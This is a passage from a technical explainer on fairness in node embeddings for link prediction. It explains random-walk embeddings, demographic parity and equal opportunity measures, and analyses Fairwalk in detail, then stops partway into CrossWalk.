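# Fairness in unsupervised node embeddings: fair random walks, adversarial filters and prior-based debiasing compared

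## Node embeddings, link prediction and the measures of fairness

A node embedding is a list of numbers that represents one member of a network. A network may connect people to their friends, researchers to their co-authors, or viewers to the films they have rated. Its members are called nodes, the connections between them are called links or edges, and the network itself is also called a graph. An embedding algorithm gives every node a vector, often of 128 numbers, so that nodes close to each other in the network get similar vectors. The embedding is unsupervised if the algorithm uses only the links, without labels that describe the nodes.

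Recommendation services use these vectors for link prediction, which means scoring pairs of nodes by how likely they are to be, or become, connected. A social network that suggests friends scores pairs of users, and a film service scores pairs of a viewer and a film. Fairness matters because the nodes are often people, whose sensitive attributes, such as gender or race, should not drive the outcome. The vectors can contain these attributes even if nobody supplies them, because of how an algorithm computes the vectors.

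### From random walks to vectors

*DeepWalk* (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014) adapts a language model called skip-gram to networks. Words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar surroundings, and skip-gram uses this by giving each word a vector that predicts the words near it. *DeepWalk* treats the sequence of nodes visited on a random walk as a sentence. Each walk starts at a node, moves to one of its neighbours with equal chances, and repeats this from the new node for a fixed number of steps. The main experiments started 80 walks from every node.

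A window then slides along each walk, and the nodes up to ten places before and after the central node count as its context. Grover and Leskovec (2016) give a small example in *node2vec*, with a window of three that looks only forward. In the walk u, s4, s5, s6, s8, s9, the context of u is s4, s5 and s6, the context of s4 is s5, s6 and s8, and the context of s5 is s6, s8 and s9. The six visited nodes yield nine co-occurrences, many of them between nodes that are not directly linked.

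The co-occurrences are all that the learning step sees. Write $f(u)$ for the vector of node $u$ and $N(u)$ for the nodes that turned up in its windows. Skip-gram looks for the vectors that maximise

$$\sum_{u}\;\sum_{n\in N(u)}\log \Pr(n\mid u),\qquad \Pr(n\mid u)=\frac{\exp\big(f(n)\cdot f(u)\big)}{\sum_{v}\exp\big(f(v)\cdot f(u)\big)}.$$

The dot product $f(n)\cdot f(u)$ multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, so it is large when they point the same way. The program begins with random vectors and corrects them one co-occurrence at a time. Differentiating the formula with respect to $f(u)$ gives the direction of each correction:

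$$f(n)-\sum_{v}\Pr(v\mid u)\,f(v).$$

Each training step moves the vector of $u$ towards the vector of a node that appears near it in a walk, and away from the average of all node vectors, weighted by the nodes' current probabilities. Two people whose walks pass through the same nodes therefore end up with similar vectors, even if no edge connects them.

In a large network, summing over all nodes at every step takes too long. Perozzi and colleagues replace the sum with a path through a binary tree, which takes about twenty yes-or-no decisions for a million nodes. Grover and Leskovec use negative sampling, which contrasts the true companion with a few nodes drawn at random. Both methods approximate the same objective.

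Node2vec adds control over the walks. When a walk has just moved from $t$ to $v$, each neighbour of $v$ is weighted for the next step by $1/p$ if it is $t$ itself, 1 if it is also a neighbour of $t$, and $1/q$ if it is two steps from $t$. Setting $p=q=1$ gives DeepWalk. A low $q$ sends the walk outwards, and a high $q$ keeps it close to $t$. Grover and Leskovec tried both on the 77 characters of *Les Misérables*, linking characters who appear together. At $q=0.5$ the vectors clustered by sub-plot, grouping characters who frequently meet. At $q=2$ they clustered by role, with characters who bridge sub-plots in one cluster and most peripheral characters in another. The parameter matters for fairness because an embedding tuned to capture communities will also encode gender or race wherever communities form along those lines.

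### From vectors to recommendations

To recommend a link between two nodes, a program has to combine their vectors into a score. The simplest way is to take the dot product and use a sigmoid function to map it to a value between 0 and 1. Alternatively, the program can multiply the two vectors component by component (the Hadamard product) and pass the resulting vector to a classifier trained on examples of linked and unlinked pairs.

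Grover and Leskovec tested their scores by deleting half the links of a network, learning the embedding from the rest, and checking whether the deleted links scored higher than an equal number of pairs that had never been linked. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On a Facebook network of 4,039 people and 88,234 friendships, node2vec and DeepWalk both reached 0.968 when the vectors of each pair were combined with the Hadamard product. The best hand-made score, the number of shared friends divided by the number of people who are friends of either, reached 0.888. Averaging the node2vec vectors instead gave only 0.727. The scoring step can therefore spoil a good embedding, and later sections show that it can also remove or add much of the fairness.

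### How an attribute gets in

People mostly link to others like themselves, a tendency sociologists call homophily. The designers of embeddings relied on this tendency. Perozzi and colleagues wanted distances between vectors to measure social similarity so that a classifier could generalise in homophilous networks. An algorithm built to recover communities will also recover the attributes that separate them.

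A small invented network illustrates the mechanism, and the later calculations use it too. It has 200 people in two groups of 100, and each person has 8 friends in their own group and 2 in the other. A random walk in this network stays within the current group with probability 0.8 at every step. After $k$ steps it is in the group where it started with probability $(1+0.6^k)/2$, which is 0.80 after one step, 0.68 after two, 0.61 after three and barely more than one half after ten. Averaged over a window of ten places, about 57 per cent of a person's context comes from their own group. This surplus is small, but it is the same for all 200 people, so vectors that separate the two groups along a shared direction fit the co-occurrences better than vectors that do not. Training will therefore tend to produce such vectors, even though it uses no group labels.

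Buyl and De Bie (2020), in *DeBayes*, embedded a network of American political blogs in two dimensions with an ordinary method that used only the hyperlinks, and the liberal and conservative blogs still separated. Deleting the sensitive attribute from the data is therefore not enough. It prevents what lawyers call disparate treatment, the direct use of the attribute, but not disparate impact, where an outcome falls more heavily on one group whatever the inputs were.

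The strength of homophily varies widely between real networks. *On Dyadic Fairness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared the density of links within groups with the density across them. In two networks of students at American universities, with gender as the attribute, same-gender pairs were 1.19 and 1.73 times as likely to have a link as mixed pairs. In three citation networks of scientific papers, with subject area standing in for a sensitive attribute, the ratio ranged from 3.7 to 19.7. The example network has a ratio of 4, so its homophily is stronger than is typical for gender and weaker than is typical for academic field.

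The harm arises when users accept recommendations and so change the network. Li and colleagues argue that if a service keeps suggesting people of the user's own religion or ethnic group, the accepted suggestions accumulate into segregation. *Fairwalk* (Rahman, Surma and colleagues, 2019) points out that a recommender biased towards the majority can also keep minority members from ever becoming widely followed. News and information travel along the same links, and *FairDrop* (Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues, 2021) cites work in which users affiliated with majority political groups received new information faster and in greater quantity.

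An embedding can amplify a network's imbalance or merely reproduce it, and the evidence for amplification is weaker than the rhetoric suggests. Rahman and colleagues trained a node2vec recommender on Instagram users in Los Angeles and London and measured how far the less numerous gender fell short of half. In Los Angeles the shortfall was 0.104 among users' existing friends and 0.103 among their recommendations. In London it was 0.097 and 0.112. On this measure, the recommender reproduced the imbalance in Los Angeles and slightly increased it in London. Reproducing an imbalance is still harmful if the original imbalance is the problem, but a remedy has to be judged against the imbalance already in the network.

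### Measuring the vectors

Researchers look for unfairness at two levels, in the vectors and in the scores. For the vectors they use a probe, a fresh classifier that they train to guess the sensitive attribute from the finished embeddings of some of the nodes and then test on the rest. Representation bias is how well the probe does. Buyl and De Bie compute it as an AUC for each group against everyone else, weighted by group size:

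$$\mathrm{RB}=\sum_{s}\frac{|V_s|}{|V|}\,\mathrm{AUC}_s,$$

where $V_s$ is the set of nodes with attribute value $s$ and $V$ the set of all nodes. (The formula printed in their paper has the weight $1/|V_s|$, which would favour small groups. Their description in words asks for weights proportional to group size, as above.) A value of 0.5 means that the probe is guessing. Here a low AUC is good news, whereas for link prediction one wants a high one.

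If one probe fails to predict an attribute from the embeddings, a stronger probe may still succeed. Buyl and De Bie therefore used two: a logistic regression, which can separate groups only with a flat boundary, and a support vector machine, which can also use curved ones.

What would perfect hiding buy? Suppose the vectors of the two groups had exactly the same distribution. Then any score computed from two vectors alone would have the same average for every combination of groups. Li and colleagues proved a less demanding version for scores that are dot products: if no vector is longer than $Q$ and the average vectors of the two groups lie at most $\delta$ apart, then the average scores of same-group and cross-group pairs differ by at most $Q\delta$. For two groups of equal size, their derivation simplifies further. Writing $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ for the two average vectors, and letting nodes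 pair with themselves as their proof does, the gap is

$$\tfrac12\|\mu_0\|^2+\tfrac12\|\mu_1\|^2-\mu_0\cdot\mu_1=\tfrac12\|\mu_0-\mu_1\|^2.$$

This can never be negative. With equal groups and dot-product scores, any difference between the group averages favours same-group pairs.

The guarantee covers only averages over all pairs, and it fails when the score depends on something besides the vectors. Buyl and De Bie note this second limit in their own method, which combines the embedding with a separate prior estimate of how likely each link is. A predictor can therefore be biased even when its vectors are not, so Buyl and De Bie, like most authors since, also measure bias in the scores directly.

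### Measuring the scores

Every pair has two ends, so a fairness measure for links has to compare combinations of groups. Let $P_{uv}$ be the score of the pair $(u,v)$, read as a probability. For groups $a$ and $b$, the average score over all $N_{ab}$ pairs with one end in each is

$$\delta_{ab}=\frac{1}{N_{ab}}\sum_{u\in V_a}\sum_{v\in V_b}P_{uv}.$$

Demographic parity holds when these averages are equal for every combination. Buyl and De Bie measure deviation from it as the largest gap, $\mathrm{DP}=\max|\delta_{ab}-\delta_{cd}|$. Equal opportunity compares only pairs that are actually linked. Its measure is $\mathrm{EO}=\max|\epsilon_{ab}-\epsilon_{cd}|$, where $\epsilon_{ab}$ is the average score of those pairs, and the best value for both measures is zero.

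In the example network, a predictor that makes no errors satisfies equal opportunity but violates demographic parity. It scores every pair of friends 1 and every other pair 0. Each person has 8 friends among the 99 others in their own group, so same-group pairs have an average score of 8/99 = 0.081. Each has 2 friends among the 100 people in the other group, so cross-group pairs have an average score of 2/100 = 0.020. Demographic parity therefore fails by 0.061. Equal opportunity holds exactly because every pair of friends scores 1, whether or not they belong to the same group.

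Enforcing parity on this network can violate equal opportunity. The network has 1,000 friendships, 800 within groups and 200 across. If a recommender may propose only 1,000 pairs, parity requires about 497 within groups and 503 across. Even if it chooses as well as possible, it must leave out some 300 real same-group friendships and propose as many cross-group pairs who are not friends. It then finds all the cross-group friendships but only 62 per cent of the same-group ones, which violates equal opportunity by 0.38. A recommender free to make more proposals could satisfy both standards by keeping all 800 same-group friendships and proposing 808 cross-group pairs, but 608 of its 1,608 proposals would then not be friendships in the network.

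The choice between parity and equal opportunity depends on whether one thinks the existing network is fair. Rahman and colleagues choose parity because the existing friendships, which serve as ground truth, are themselves biased. Buyl and De Bie object that parity can severely reduce predictive accuracy, and that in some applications nobody would call a perfect predictor discriminatory for reflecting the facts. Both positions are reasonable, but equal opportunity makes the stronger assumption. It treats the links that exist as the links that ought to exist, so it can be satisfied as easily on a network shaped by exclusion as on one shaped by personal preference. It therefore can't be used to measure whether a method meant to reduce segregation has done so.

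### One name, several measures

A good part of the literature pools the combinations into just two classes. Li and colleagues call this dyadic fairness: it compares pairs from the same group with pairs from different groups. Marey, Viard and Laclau (2026), in *k-hop Fairness*, give the formulas now standard in the field. With $\hat Y$ for the predicted score, $Y$ for the true state of the pair (1 if there is a link), and $S$ and $S'$ for the attributes of its two ends,

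$$\Delta\mathrm{DP}=\big|\,\mathbb{E}(\hat Y\mid S=S')-\mathbb{E}(\hat Y\mid S\neq S')\,\big|,$$

$$\Delta\mathrm{EO}=\big|\,\mathbb{E}(\hat Y\mid S=S',Y=1)-\mathbb{E}(\hat Y\mid S\neq S',Y=1)\,\big|.$$

In the example network the pooling changes nothing, since the two groups behave alike. It can change everything elsewhere. Let pairs within one group average 0.12, pairs within an equally large second group 0.04, and mixed pairs 0.08. The same-group average is then 0.08 as well, and $\Delta\mathrm{DP}$ is zero, while the largest gap between combinations is 0.08. (Marey and colleagues have a further complaint, that neither version takes account of how far apart two people are in the network, which a later section takes up.)

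Spinelli and colleagues distinguish three ways of grouping pairs. The "mixed" grouping separates same-group pairs from cross-group pairs, while the "sub-group" version keeps every combination of groups separate. They propose an intermediate "group" version that counts each pair once for the group at either end, giving as many classes of pairs as there are groups of people. They applied all three to the predictions of one neural network on Cora, a citation network with seven subject areas. The parity gap, in percentage points, was 53.5 for the mixed grouping, 13.6 for the group version and 88.3 for the sub-group version. Seven areas make 28 combinations, and the largest gap is the difference between the two most extreme, so it tends to grow with the number of groups.

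Rahman and colleagues work with recommendations in place of scores. They take the highest-scoring pairs as the recommendations, compute for each combination the share of its pairs that made the cut,

$$\alpha_{ab}=\frac{\text{recommended pairs from }a\text{ to }b}{\text{all pairs from }a\text{ to }b},$$

and report the variance of these rates over all combinations. They count ordered pairs, so that recommending a woman to a man is a different case from recommending a man to a woman, and a two-valued attribute gives four rates. Because a variance squares the differences, its percentages flatter: a method that halves every gap cuts the variance by three quarters.

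The choice of test pairs matters at least as much as the formula. Buyl and De Bie test on a fifth of the links and an equal number of unlinked pairs. Half the pairs in such a sample are linked, compared with one in twenty in the whole example network, so all the rates are higher. The table shows the measures for the same flawless predictor. The variance is calculated by taking exactly the 1,000 friendships as the predictor's recommendations.

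| Measure | Value for a perfect predictor of the example network |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity, largest gap between combinations, all pairs | 0.061 |
| Demographic parity, same-group against cross-group, all pairs | 0.061 |
| Demographic parity, each pair counted for the group at either end | 0 |
| Demographic parity, same-group against cross-group, on 200 links and 200 random unlinked pairs | 0.35 |
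| Variance of recommendation rates over the four ordered combinations | 0.0009 |
| Equal opportunity, either version | 0 |

The papers also use the same names for different measures. "EO" means equal opportunity in Buyl and De Bie but equalized odds in Spinelli and colleagues, a stricter standard that takes the larger of the gaps among linked and unlinked pairs. Buyl and De Bie report "representation bias" as an AUC, where chance is 0.5. Spinelli and colleagues report it as balanced accuracy, where chance depends on the number of groups, so complete concealment gives a score of 20 per cent with five groups and 50 per cent with two. *Unbiased Graph Embedding with Biased Graph Observations* (2021) uses the same gap formulas as Buyl and De Bie, with a sigmoid to turn scores into probabilities. *CrossWalk* (2021) uses its own disparity measure over the types of link and tests it on equal numbers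 of linked and unlinked pairs within each type, which removes differences in density between types from the test. Comparing figures across these papers is therefore close to meaningless, and only experiments that run several methods under one protocol can rank them.

### Where a method can intervene

A fairness remedy can act at three points between a network's links and the recommendations made from them. The first is the random walks, or the edges they follow. Changing these alters the co-occurrences that skip-gram trains on, but not skip-gram itself. Fairwalk, CrossWalk and the edge weights of UGE (the method of *Unbiased Graph Embedding*) work this way, as does FairDrop, which randomly deletes some same-group links during training. The second is the vectors themselves, which the adversarial filters of Avishek Bose and William Hamilton alter to prevent a classifier from predicting the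 sensitive attribute. The third is the probability model that predicts links from the vectors. DeBayes lets this model account for group differences so that the vectors need not.

Marey and colleagues sort the methods differently, by whether they act before, during or after training, which puts Fairwalk, CrossWalk and DeBayes in one class. Sorting the methods by where they intervene is more useful for determining which kind of fairness each can deliver. Fairwalk and CrossWalk change the input to skip-gram and affect the scores only through the vectors, whereas DeBayes can change the scores of a finished embedding by replacing one part of the formula.

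## Fairwalk: giving each group an equal chance at every step of a random walk

Fairwalk changes how node2vec picks the next node in a random walk. It first picks a group and then a neighbour from that group, rather than picking from all neighbours at once. Rahman and colleagues proposed it in 2019 to give every user a more varied neighbourhood in the training data. The method remains a common baseline. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026), a reproducibility study, ran it with the original walk length, number of walks and embedding size.

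### The walk, step by step

The program starts 20 walks at every node, each 80 nodes long. At every step of a walk it does the following:

1. It adds the current node to the record of the walk.
2. It lists the attribute values that occur among that node's neighbours.
3. It picks one of these values, each with the same chance.
4. It picks one of the neighbours with that value, again with equal chances, and moves there.

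Skip-gram then trains on the finished walks exactly as in node2vec. The parameters $p$ and $q$ have no effect, because the baseline Rahman and colleagues describe is node2vec with $p=q=1$.

Suppose the neighbours of node $u$ have $K_u$ different attribute values between them, and $n_s$ of the neighbours have the value $s$. The chance of stepping from $u$ to a particular neighbour $v$ with value $s$ is then

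$$\Pr(u\to v)=\frac{1}{K_u\,n_s}.$$

In the example network everyone has 8 friends in their own group and 2 in the other, so $K_u$ is 2. The chance of crossing to the other group rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The walk now moves to each cross-group friend with probability 0.25, up from 0.10, and to each same-group friend with probability 0.0625, down from 0.10. Since every step is now equally likely to land in either group, the share of a person's context that comes from their own group falls from about 57 per cent to 50.

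Because Fairwalk gives each group an equal chance, it can also make a walk more likely to stay within a group. For someone with 2 friends in their own group and 8 in the other, it raises the chance of staying from 0.2 to 0.5. It can also greatly increase the weight on one person. If 49 of a user's 50 friends belong to one group, the remaining friend receives half of all steps from that user, 25 times as many as before. This helps to explain why minorities appeared more often in Rahman and colleagues' fair walks than in ordinary ones. A minority member is often one of very few minority friends of several majority users, and receives a large share of the steps from each of them. Rahman and colleagues consider this an advantage because it gives skip-gram more data for learning minority members' vectors.

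### Neighbourhoods with only one group

Fairwalk can only choose between groups that are present among a person's friends. If all the friends share one attribute value, $K_u$ is 1 and the formula gives each friend the same chance, as in an ordinary walk.

A variant of the example network shows how much this can matter. In each group, half the people have 10 friends, all from their own group, and the other half have 6 from their own group and 4 from the other. The averages are still 8 same-group friends and 2 from the other group, so overall homophily is the same.

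| Chance at one step | Ordinary walk | Fairwalk |
|---|---|---|
| Original network: crossing to the other group | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Variant, isolated half: crossing | 0 | 0 |
| Variant, mixed half: crossing | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Variant, mixed half: each cross-group friend | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| Variant, mixed half: each same-group friend | 0.10 | 0.083 |
| Variant, average over everyone: crossing | 0.20 | 0.25 |

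The average chance of crossing rises by 0.05, compared with 0.30 before, and the whole increase goes to people who already had friends in both groups. Fairwalk also changes how often each person is visited. In an ordinary walk everyone here receives the same number of visits in the long run, because everyone has 10 friends. Under Fairwalk each member of the mixed half receives 20 per cent more visits than each member of the isolated half. The people most cut off from the other group are therefore no more likely to cross at their own step, and they make up a smaller share of the training data. Marey and colleagues make a similar criticism of the usual fairness measures, which a recommender can satisfy by adding cross-group links where such links already exist.

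Neighbourhoods that contain only one group are most likely in sparse networks. If each friend independently belonged to a person's own group with probability 0.8, someone with 10 friends would have an 11 per cent chance of having friends only from that group, and someone with 3 friends would have a 51 per cent chance. Buyl and De Bie tested Fairwalk on a network of 3,980 computer scientists linked by joint papers, with the continent of their institution as the attribute. The scientists have 3.5 co-authors each on average, and Fairwalk made no significant difference. Buyl and De Bie suggest this may be because many of the scientists had co-authors from only one continent.

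Distance from the border between groups adds to the problem. *CrossWalk* gives the example of a small group with only one member who knows outsiders. A fair walk that starts elsewhere in this group behaves like an ordinary walk until it reaches that member by chance. CrossWalk, the subject of the next section, steers walks toward the border.

### Equality of representation

Rahman and colleagues did not design Fairwalk mainly for demographic parity. They wanted recommendations in which all groups are equally represented, and they defined a measure for this, equality of representation. At the level of users, let $\text{share}_z(u)$ be the fraction of the people recommended to user $u$ who have attribute value $z$. With $|Z|$ possible values and $|U|$ users, the bias for the value $z$ is

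$$\mathrm{bias}(z)=\left|\frac{1}{|Z|}-\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u}\text{share}_z(u)\right|.$$

The target is an equal share for each group, whatever its size: one half each for two genders and one third each for three racial groups, even if one of them makes up only 3 per cent of users. This is a demanding standard and an odd one to apply to friendships. If 3 per cent of users filled a third of all recommendations, the average member of that group would be recommended about sixteen times as often as the average member of the rest. A third is also an arbitrary target, since it depends on how many categories the researchers chose, though there is a case for over-representing people who would otherwise remain invisible. Rahman and colleagues mention that one could tune Fairwalk to maintain real-world ratios between groups, but they did not try it.

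A more serious weakness is that the formula averages over all users before comparing the groups. If a recommender on the example network suggests only people from the user's own group, half the users see only one group and the other half see only the other. The average share of each group is then exactly one half, so the measured bias is zero despite complete segregation.

The network-level version avoids this. It counts the recommendations for every ordered combination of groups and takes the variance of the counts, so the segregated recommender would score badly. The score is again best when the absolute numbers are equal, which requires as many recommended pairs within a tiny group as within the majority.

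### The Instagram experiment

Rahman and colleagues tested the method on Instagram data from 2016, counting two users as friends if each followed the other. The Los Angeles network had 82,607 users and 482,305 friendships, and the London network had 53,902 users and 165,184 friendships. Instagram supplied neither gender nor race, so the researchers used Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, to guess both from profile photos. They kept only users for whom the most likely label was at least 20 percentage points ahead of the next.

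They split the friendships into five parts and ran the experiment five times, each time learning the embedding from four parts and holding out the other. For each user, they took the 100 non-friends with the most similar vectors as candidates. They scored each pair with a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of decision trees (here 100), using the Hadamard product of the pair's two vectors as input. The highest-scoring 20 per cent of all candidate pairs became the recommendations. They ran Fairwalk separately for gender and race.

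Recommendation rates for same-gender and same-race pairs fell in every comparison, and rates for mixed pairs rose. The variance of the rates, which the paper uses to measure demographic parity, fell by 61 per cent for gender and 68 per cent for race in Los Angeles. For London, the paper reports falls of 91 per cent for gender and 61 per cent for race, but its variances for London gender, $1.1\times10^{-8}$ and $0.2\times10^{-8}$, imply a fall of about 82 per cent. Using that figure, the typical gap between rates, which is the square root of the variance, shrank by a smaller but still substantial 38 to 57 per cent across the two cities. The network-level measure of equal representation improved less, with variance falling by 21 to 36 per cent and the typical gap by 11 to 20 per cent.

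User-level bias fell by 32 per cent on average in Los Angeles and by 14 per cent in London. The bias figures can be turned back into the shares of recommendations from which they came:

| Group, as labelled by Face++ | Share of users | Share of node2vec recommendations | Share of Fairwalk recommendations | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, women | 62.6% | 60.3% | 56.8% | 50% |
| Los Angeles, Caucasian | 72.2% | 72.0% | 62.1% | 33.3% |
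| Los Angeles, African | 21.9% | 21.8% | 27.9% | 33.3% |
| Los Angeles, Asian | 5.9% | 6.1% | 9.9% | 33.3% |
| London, women | 62.3% | 61.2% | 59.5% | 50% |
| London, Caucasian | 80.7% | 80.7% | 75.0% | 33.3% |
| London, African | 15.9% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 33.3% |
| London, Asian | 3.4% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 33.3% |

On average, node2vec recommended each racial group almost exactly in proportion to its numbers. If fairness means proportional shares, Fairwalk had no bias to correct here and introduced some. These results are an improvement only if fairness means equal shares, and even then a modest one, since Asian users in London went from 3.5 to 5.1 per cent of recommendations, against a target of 33.3. The parity results are easier to defend because parity compares rates, which account for group size.

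Fairwalk may have had less effect in London because many users there had friends from only one group. Users had about 6 friends on average in London and 12 in Los Angeles. About 85 per cent of Caucasian users' friendships in London were with other Caucasian users, compared with 78 per cent in Los Angeles. If each friend's race were drawn independently at these rates, about 38 per cent of Caucasian users with 6 friends in London would have only Caucasian friends, compared with 5 per cent of those with 12 friends in Los Angeles. This estimate is rough, because friends' races are not independent and many users have far fewer friends than the average.

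The labels are the experiment's weakest part. Jung, An and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring Social Media Users’ Demographics from Profile Pictures*, ran Face++ on 10,309 Twitter profile pictures, and it found a face in only 35 per cent of them. They checked 2,402 pictures in which it had found exactly one face and judged that 2,039 could reasonably show the account holder. The rest included celebrities, cartoon heroes and groups of people. Even a photo of the right person can produce the wrong label. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial gender classifiers and found error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women, against at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. The 20-point threshold removes doubtful guesses but leaves confident mistakes in the data. Because the experiment uses the same labels to steer the walks and measure the result,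 it cannot show how Fairwalk treats people whom the software put in the wrong group.

### What the lost accuracy means

Fairwalk's recommendations were less accurate than node2vec's at every number of recommendations tried. Both precision (the share of recommendations that matched a held-back friendship) and recall (the share of held-back friendships that were recommended) were lower. The loss was greater for race than for gender. Rahman and colleagues see the lower accuracy as a sign of success, because the held-back friendships come from a network that grew in a biased way, and a recommender that does not reproduce that bias must miss some of them.

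This could well be part of the explanation, but the loss alone is no evidence for it. A recommender that chose pairs at random would also lose precision and recall, and it would satisfy demographic parity. To tell a correction from noise, we would need to know which friendships Fairwalk missed. If it removed only bias, it should lose same-group friendships and keep or gain cross-group ones, but we can't check this because the paper reports only totals.

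Another way to test this interpretation is to run Fairwalk on a network with little bias. *All of the Fairness for Edge Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2020) did this with the Facebook network introduced earlier, using gender as the attribute. It measured homophily with the assortativity coefficient, which is 1 when people link only within their own group and 0 when group makes no difference. The coefficient for gender on Facebook is 0.09, but Fairwalk nevertheless reduced the AUC for link prediction from 0.98 to 0.85. On two strongly homophilous networks, the political blogs (0.81) and a version of the co-author network (0.83), the AUC did not change.

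If the loss came only from departing from biased growth, the pattern should have been the reverse. On Facebook, a more likely cause is that Fairwalk reweights friends even when the imbalance among them means nothing. Someone with 30 male and 10 female friends may live in a network with more men, or have met more men by chance. Fairwalk still gives each woman three times the weight of each man, which distorts how the walk represents closeness between people. With about 44 friends per person, most Facebook neighbourhoods contain both genders, so this distortion can occur almost everywhere. In the co-authorship network, Fairwalk has nothing to change in many neighbourhoods, which would explain why it did neither harm nor good there. At least part of the loss therefore comes from losing information about how close people are.

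### Why a probe can still find the group

In the example network, Fairwalk makes each person's context exactly half own-group and half other-group. The vectors can still reveal the group, because skip-gram learns from how often each individual companion appears, not from group totals.

Kojaku, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Residual2Vec*, give a formula for what the vectors encode. Skip-gram programs store a second vector $c(j)$ for each node in its role as a companion. With as many dimensions as nodes, the model can fit the walks perfectly, and one such solution satisfies

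$$f(i)\cdot c(j)=\ln\frac{P(j\mid i)}{P_0(j\mid i)},$$

where $P(j\mid i)$ is the share of $i$'s context that consists of $j$, and $P_0(j\mid i)$ is a baseline, which for DeepWalk is one divided by the number of nodes. Pairs that never meet would have a value of minus infinity, so a common remedy is to replace all negative values with zero.

For simplicity, this calculation uses the example network with a window of one step and a baseline of 1/200. Under Fairwalk, a same-group friend has the value $\ln(0.0625\times200)=2.53$ and a cross-group friend $\ln(0.25\times200)=3.91$. Averaged over all pairs, friends or not, this gives 0.204 for same-group pairs and 0.078 for cross-group pairs, compared with 0.242 and 0.060 in an ordinary walk. Fairwalk therefore reduces the ratio between the averages from 4.0 to 2.6 but does not bring it to 1. The gap remains because, after taking logarithms, the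 values for eight fairly frequent companions add up to more than those for two very frequent ones, even when both sets take the same share of the steps. Vectors that reproduce these values must have different averages for the two groups, which is enough for a simple probe. A longer window and fewer dimensions would change the numbers, but the method does not force the averages to coincide.

Measurements support this. On the political blogs, *All of the Fairness for Edge Prediction with Optimal Transport* found a probe AUC of 0.97 with node2vec and 0.96 with Fairwalk. The ratio of prediction rates, where 1 is parity, rose from 0.10 to 0.20. The predictions became somewhat more balanced, but the vectors revealed political leaning about as clearly as before. The probe AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.61 for gender on Facebook and stayed at 0.77 for continent among the co-authors.

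*Unbiased Graph Embedding with Biased Graph Observations* used data from Pokec, a Slovak social network, and measured how often a probe correctly predicted users' region and gender from their vectors. Fairwalk reduced the probe's accuracy on region only from 86.9 to 85.3 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random vectors. Accuracy on gender was already close to chance and rose from 52.4 to 52.9 per cent. The paper found no "obvious debiasing effect" and concluded that fair predictions in one task do not prove that the vectors are unbiased, so the same vectors can still produce unfair results in another.

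Fairwalk can even increase bias. When Buyl and De Bie applied it to MovieLens, a network of viewers and the films they rated, gender became easier to predict from the embeddings, a rise in representation bias that they called surprising. Demographic parity improved, but equal opportunity got worse. The network's structure at least shows why Fairwalk can do little there. A viewer's neighbours are all films, which have no gender, so Fairwalk doesn't change the step from viewer to film. It balances only the step from a film back to a viewer, and a woman's walks still begin with the films she rated. *Unbiased Graph Embedding with Biased Graph Observations* left Fairwalk out of its own film experiment because the network has no links between users.

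### Several attributes at once

A service may need to protect gender, race and age together, but Fairwalk balances one attribute at a time. The obvious extension is to treat each combination of values as a group, but this can leave the individual attributes unbalanced. Consider someone with ten friends: seven white women, two white men and one black woman. Balancing gender alone would give men half the steps, and balancing race alone would give the black woman half. Balancing the three combinations present gives each a third, so women and white friends each receive two thirds of the steps in total. The black woman's share rises from a tenth in an ordinary random walk to a third.

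The difficulty grows quickly with the number of attributes. MovieLens records 2 genders, 7 age brackets and 21 occupations, which make 294 combinations in a dataset of only 2,625 viewers and films. Most combinations would be missing from most neighbourhoods, and many of those present would consist of one person. *CrossWalk* points out that even a single attribute causes problems if it has many values. A walker whose neighbours belong to many groups has only a small chance of staying in its own, so the walk tends to leave the community where it began.

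Buyl and De Bie concluded that Fairwalk "can not be trivially extended" to several attributes and applied it only to gender on MovieLens. The probe's success at predicting age and occupation stayed roughly the same. Rahman and colleagues suggested a weighted combination of models for groups such as Asian women, but left it to future work. Without such a combination, a service would have to train a separate embedding for each attribute and decide which to use for its recommendations.

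## CrossWalk and UGE: changing how much each edge counts

Fairwalk cannot redirect a walk inside a neighbourhood where all nodes share an attribute, and it distorts neighbourhoods whose imbalance only reflects the make-up of the network. Two methods published in 2022 each address one of these weaknesses by changing how much each edge counts in training. CrossWalk, by Ahmad Khajehnejad and colleagues, gives more weight to edges that lead towards another group, including edges deep inside a group. UGE (unbiased graph embedding), by Nan Wang, Lu Lin, Jundong Li and Hongning Wang, gives less weight to edges between groups that are linked unusually often, so that the network resembles one in which the sensitive attribute had no influence.

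### How CrossWalk steers a walk

CrossWalk begins by estimating how close each node is to another group. The program starts $r$ ordinary random walks at node $v$, each $d$ nodes long, and records what share of the visited nodes belong to a different group from $v$:

$$m(v)=\frac{\text{visits to nodes outside } v\text{'s group}}{r\times d}.$$

*CrossWalk* does not give values for $r$ and $d$. In *crosswalk reproduction*, the example code by Kretschmar, Sträter and colleagues uses 1,000 walks of length 5 from each node.

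The program then gives every edge a new weight. Let $N_v$ be the neighbours of $v$ in its own group, $N_v^c$ its neighbours in another group $c$, and $|R_v|$ the number of other groups among its neighbours. If all edges counted equally before, the new weight of the step from $v$ to $u$ is

$$w'_{vu}=\begin{cases}(1-\alpha)\,\dfrac{m(u)^p}{\sum_{z\in N_v}m(z)^p} & \text{if } u \text{ is in the same group as } v,\\[2ex] \dfrac{\alpha}{|R_v|}\,\dfrac{m(u)^p}{\sum_{z\in N_v^c}m(z)^p} & \text{if } u \text{ is in another group } c.\end{cases}$$

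The parameter $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the total chance of leaving the group, which the formula divides equally among the other groups present. The parameter $p$ controls how strongly the walk favours neighbours close to a boundary. When there are two groups, $\alpha=0.5$ and all neighbours are equally close to the boundary, the formula gives the same probabilities as Fairwalk. This is the case in the original example network, so CrossWalk would make the same changes there as Fairwalk.

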